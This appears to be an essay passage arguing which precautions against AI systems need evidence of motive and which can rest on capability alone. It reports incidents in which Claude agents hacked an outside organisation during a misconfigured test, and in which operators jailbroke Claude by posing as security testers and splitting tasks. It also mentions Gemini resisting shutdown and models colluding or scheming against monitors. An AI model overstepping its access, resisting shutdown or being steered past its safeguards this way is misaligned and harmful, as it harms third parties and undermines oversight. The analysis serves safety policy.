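Greater ability gives a system a reason to take over only if its goals last long enough for a takeover to help. Control must also serve those goals better than the best peaceful alternative, even after accounting for the system's scruples and the risk of failure. A translation system that cared only about the page in front of it would gain nothing from taking over, even if it became a thousand times better at hacking. The same improvement could lead a system to stop cooperating if it had few scruples and a lasting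 goal that it couldn't be sure of achieving through cooperation.

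## Whether precaution requires proof of motive

People can take some precautions against an AI system before they know its motives. A pharmacist, for example, keeps morphine in a locked cabinet without suspecting any particular customer of wanting to steal it. She would need evidence to report someone to the police, but not to lock the cabinet.

### Threats between states

Defence analysts have long faced a similar problem with foreign armies. Their usual formula is that perceived threat equals estimated capability times estimated intent, which Greenhough, in *The origin of threat assessment*, traces to a 1958 paper by J. David Singer. "Intent" here means the other side's wish to attack, which is closer to what we have called motive. Because the formula multiplies the two, perceived threat is zero if either is zero.

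If a rival's army doubles in size and we learn nothing new about its government's intent, the threat also doubles under the formula. The only exception is a rival whose intent we put at exactly zero, and we could rarely be that sure.

Military planners often plan for what a rival could do, whatever it seems to want, because intentions can change faster than armies. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, explains that a government's peaceful intentions today are a poor guarantee of peace later, because leaders change their minds, new leaders replace them, and no government can bind its successors.

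But Jervis also warns that states can frighten one another even when all of them want only to be safe. Many of the things a state does to protect itself make other states less secure, a problem he calls the *security dilemma*. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could raid any country with a coast. A neighbour that judged Britain only by its ships would have had to treat it as a threat, even if Britain wanted only safe trade. Bars on a householder's windows don't create this problem, because they keep burglars out without making the neighbours less safe.

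Overreacting to a capability can be dangerous. *The Danger of False Peril* (Stigler 2016) gives the example of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when President Kennedy put the chance of war with the Soviet Union at between one in three and even. Stigler thinks the United States could have tolerated the missiles in Cuba, because it later lived with a far greater threat as the Soviet arsenal grew from 3,322 warheads at the time of the crisis to about 45,000 in 1986. The two countries may have avoided war only through luck, so their survival doesn't prove that the risk was small. But Stigler is right that Kennedy's response carried a large risk of its own.

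### How well the comparison fits AI

An AI's motives, like a foreign government's, are hard to observe, and they can change even faster. A developer can retrain a model in weeks, and a user can give it a new objective in one sentence. Alarming statements from either are weak evidence of motive. Stigler suggests that when the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told Western diplomats "We will bury you", he may have been performing for his own colleagues, much as a chatbot may be playing a character.

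Jervis's account of vulnerability also applies to AI. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could wait until an aggressor had shown its intentions, because it was an island and hard to invade. Austria had strong neighbours on every side and could not safely wait. A company that can restore all its systems from backups by tomorrow is in a position similar to Britain's if one of its agents behaves oddly. A country that has let AI run its power grid and cannot run it by hand is more like Austria.

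However, Google DeepMind's researchers ran Gemini a thousand times with one detail changed, which no government can do with its rival. AI developers can also read much of a model's reasoning and change its training, so they have less justification than generals for planning as if they could not know their subject's motives.

Many precautions against AI pose little threat to the system they restrict. Cutting off a test machine's internet connection takes nothing away from an agent that was only supposed to use that machine. But threatening to shut a system down might give it more reason to resist if it has lasting goals. The security dilemma applies most directly to people, since a country that builds a hacking AI to test its own defences will alarm its neighbours.

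Singer's formula gives a threat of zero when there is no hostile intent. That may be reasonable for an army, which usually acts only on orders, but an AI with no wish to dominate can still do serious harm, either by pursuing a narrow goal or by serving a person who has a harmful one.

### Harm from a narrow goal

Schneier and Raghavan (2026), in *Measuring the Tendency of AI Agents to Go Rogue*, compare AI agents to the genies of folklore, who grant wishes literally. An agent told to save money on a user's phone plan might cancel the plan. Schneier and Raghavan call the gap between what people say and what they mean the "Genie coefficient". They want researchers to develop a measure of it, because existing benchmarks score how well a model does a task, not whether it did what the user meant. They expect companies to compete on this measure and improve.

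The agents that attacked Hugging Face did their damage while trying to pass a test. In another case, an AI probably didn't realise its victim was real. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four intrusions by Claude models during security exercises. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but someone had misconfigured it and they were online.

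The earliest of the four, in January 2026, involved an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.6. According to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'*, the model accidentally gave the machine it was meant to attack a duplicate network address, which broke the machine and made the task impossible. It tried eight times to leave the exercise and couldn't, then looked for another way to finish and found a machine belonging to an outside organisation. It used a password from a file there to gain administrator access, collected more credentials and viewed one person's private information.

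The model considered that the machine might belong to an unrelated third party in only 1% of the reasoning blocks Anthropic examined. When Anthropic questioned it afterwards, it described the machine as built for the exercise in 79% of its answers. In the other 21%, it accepted that the machine was real but thought the exercise included it. A model's later account of itself is weak evidence, but here it matches the reasoning at the time. This incident worried Anthropic less than the other three, partly because the model had tried to stop.

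The model's innocence made no difference to the organisation, whose credentials were compromised either way. Anthropic took months to discover the intrusion. Its first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, missed it. After finding it in August, the company searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other cases as serious. Disconnecting the machines properly would have prevented all four intrusions, regardless of the models' motives.

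### A person with a motive

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that spies had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and judged with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored it.

The group chose the targets and built a system around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. To get past Claude's training against hacking, the group pretended to work for a legitimate security company testing its clients' defences. It also split the attack into small jobs that looked harmless on their own. Claude looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign.

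A small number of the attacks succeeded. Claude also made mistakes, such as reporting passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results. Most of these details come only from Anthropic, which had access to the accounts but also an interest in how the story sounded.

Nothing in the report suggests that Claude wanted to spy on anyone. The operators did, and they used Claude to do the work. Better values would have helped only if Claude had recognised that the operators' story was false, because a model that sincerely wants to protect companies from hackers might work hard on what it believes is a defensive test. So even if a developer could prove that its model had no wish to dominate, it would still have good reasons to check who was using the model and to watch for attacks.

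### Capability thresholds

AI companies have built their safety policies mainly around capability. METR's list of these policies includes those of Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. A typical policy names a few dangerous abilities, such as helping to make biological weapons or carrying out cyberattacks, and sets a level for each. If tests show that a model has reached that level, or the company cannot rule it out, the company is supposed to add safeguards.

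OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in 2025, has two capability levels. A model with "High" capability in hacking needs adequate safeguards before release. A model with "Critical" capability also needs them during development, since it could do harm before any customer had used it. Testers usually measure elicited capability because they want to know the most the model could do for a spy or a thief.

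A model's propensities matter mostly at the next stage, when a company has to argue that its safeguards are good enough. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, the company can argue that a misaligned model could not cause the harm by itself, that the model reliably follows instructions and human values, or that oversight would catch it. Only the second argument depends on what the model tends to do.

Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework sets a capability threshold for scheming. A model reaches the first level when it understands its situation well enough, and can act stealthily enough, that the company can no longer rule out the model seriously undermining human control. The company does not have to find that the model wants to do so.

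Anthropic now covers propensity in its risk reports. METR reviewed the section on misalignment in high-stakes settings in the August 2026 report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their review as relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication but redacted nothing.

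Capability thresholds let a company act on something it can test today, but a model below the threshold can still do harm. The unfinished Opus 4.6 got into its victim's machine with a password it found in a file, which doesn't take much skill. A threshold also treats two equally skilled models alike, even if one breaks rules a hundred times as often as the other.

### Investigating motives after an incident

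On 28 July 2026, METR published a proposal for learning more about propensity after something has gone wrong. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, companies would keep a systematic record of incidents in which agents defied people's intentions and investigate the worst ones in depth. Independent researchers would lead those investigations or at least review them thoroughly.

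The investigators would first establish which models took part, which safeguards were on, how the agents' reasoning developed, and whether the agents deceived people or colluded. They would also ask whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Then they would look for the cause, which might be that particular training runs had rewarded similar behaviour, and judge whether the company's planned remedy dealt with that cause.

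METR wants investigators to be able to rerun the models in similar situations, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for earlier cases. For the most thorough investigations, it suggests retraining a model without part of its data to see whether the behaviour disappears. All this could take weeks or months, so METR also suggests quicker, narrower inquiries to establish the basic facts.

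Researchers have good reason to investigate alarming behaviour before drawing conclusions about motive. *If we had a misalignment warning shot, would we be able to tell?* argues that a harmful action is not enough to show misalignment, and says that such investigations have mostly found benign explanations, as with Gemini's resistance to shutdown. Many of those cases came from staged tests, though. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) points out that behaviour in such tests may not occur in real settings, and calls for researchers to collect evidence of scheming from real use.

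The investigation of the Hugging Face attack fell well short of METR's proposal because the investigators had only six days and could not run the main model. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* quotes Congressman Suhas Subramanyam complaining that even reporting such incidents is still voluntary. Access has since improved at Anthropic, which in October 2026 gave METR researchers the same access as its employees. However, a security specialist quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* doubts that six people can audit such a company.

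Nobody should wait for an investigation into motive before containing an agent that is attacking someone. But containment can destroy evidence. OpenAI had an obvious reason to deactivate the model behind most of the July attack, but doing so prevented the most informative test of its motive. A company could avoid this by keeping a copy that investigators can run on computers with no outside connection.

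### What a precaution is worth

A simple rule is that a precaution is worth taking if it costs less than the expected loss, which is the probability of the harm times the size of the loss. This assumes that the precaution would prevent the harm completely. If it would prevent only half of the harm, we have to halve the expected loss before comparing it with the cost.

Suppose a company is about to test a hacking agent for a year. The numbers are invented.

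| How the harm could happen | Probability | Loss | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent breaks into an outside company to finish its task | 2% | $100 million | $2 million |
| A criminal steals the agent or tricks it into helping | 1% | $200 million | $2 million |
| The agent pursues lasting control over people | 0.01% | $10 billion | $1 million |

The expected loss is $5 million. The company should spend $3 million on sealed computers and guards if that would prevent all three kinds of harm. If someone deletes the last row because they think it is science fiction, the expected loss is still $4 million. The two sides in the argument about motive should therefore agree on this precaution. Both should reject it if it would prevent only half the harm, since it would then save at most $2.5 million.

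Now suppose the company considers cancelling the whole project, which would cost $50 million. The first two rows justify only $4 million of this. To justify the other $46 million, the risk that the agent pursues lasting control would have to be 0.46% instead of 0.01%. Whether to cancel depends almost entirely on the agent's motives and its chance of success, so the company would need much better evidence about both.

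### Tiny probabilities of enormous losses

This kind of calculation can go wrong when the loss is large enough. If someone values the survival of civilisation at $10 quadrillion, a one-in-a-billion chance of losing it is an expected loss of $10 million, twice the total in the table. They could justify any precaution by assuming a large enough loss. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the problem in *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), in which an unarmed mugger asks for a man's wallet and promises an immense reward the next day. The mugger is almost certainly lying, but he can keep raising the reward until even a tiny chance that he is telling the truth seems to make the trade worthwhile.

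People who worry about AI often argue that the probability of catastrophe is not tiny. Carlsmith's estimate of an existential catastrophe was 5% and later more than 10%, and we routinely insure against much less likely events. This argument is fair for anyone who accepts such an estimate, but it won't persuade someone who thinks the probability is one in a billion. The estimates also depend on judgements about motive that nobody has been able to check.

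Another reply is that a bigger promise should be harder to believe. If the mugger's credibility falls tenfold whenever he promises ten times as much, the expected reward never grows. The same reasoning would help with AI forecasts, since permanent rule over humanity requires more things to go right for the AI than a week-long blackout does. But the probability need not fall as fast as the loss grows, so some very large risks may still deserve a lot of attention.

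We could also ignore any probability below some cut-off, say one in a million. This would stop the mugger, but the cut-off is arbitrary, and a thousand separate risks just below it would add up to a chance of nearly one in a thousand.

I find it more useful to apply the calculation to the precaution as well. Cancelling an AI project might delay a cure for a disease, and trying to stop another country's project by force might start a war. Anyone who counts a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster from AI must also count equally remote disasters from trying to prevent it. Some of these dangers can be far from remote, as Kennedy's 1962 estimate of the risk of war suggests.

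None of this affects the sealed computers, which were worth buying because of a 2% risk and a 1% risk.

### Which measures need evidence about motive

The case for precautions that are easy to adopt and reverse can rest on capability alone. More burdensome measures, and any decision to trust a system, depend more on the system's motives.

| Measure | Does it need evidence about an AI's motive? |
|---|---|
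| Disconnecting test machines from the internet | No, because a capable agent could do harm by mistake |
| Limiting and recording an agent's use of passwords | No |
| Checking who uses a model's hacking abilities | No, because the worry is about the users' motives |
| Reporting serious incidents to a regulator | No, though the report should include any evidence of motive |
| Choosing how to retrain a model after an incident | Yes, because confusion and score-seeking need different remedies |
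| Letting one model monitor others | Yes, because a model loyal to its group might keep quiet |
| Halting development for years | Usually, because the cost is so high |

Capability alone could justify a long halt if the expected harm from accidents and misuse were large enough. But MIRI's case for one depends on the claim that a superintelligent system would have a motive to take actions that wipe us out, so that claim needs support.

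Removing a precaution also takes evidence. Failing to show that a model is dangerous does not show that it is safe to give it unsupervised access to the company's passwords. To justify that access, a developer could try to show that the model lacks the ability to do serious harm, that other safeguards would stop it, or that it wouldn't try.

Much of METR's reassurance about the agents of early 2026 rested on the agents' inability to hide a large rogue deployment. That argument gets weaker as models become more capable. Once it fails, a company that wants to give its agents the same freedom will need either safeguards that work even when an agent tries to defeat them, or much better evidence than anyone has now about what its agents would try to do.
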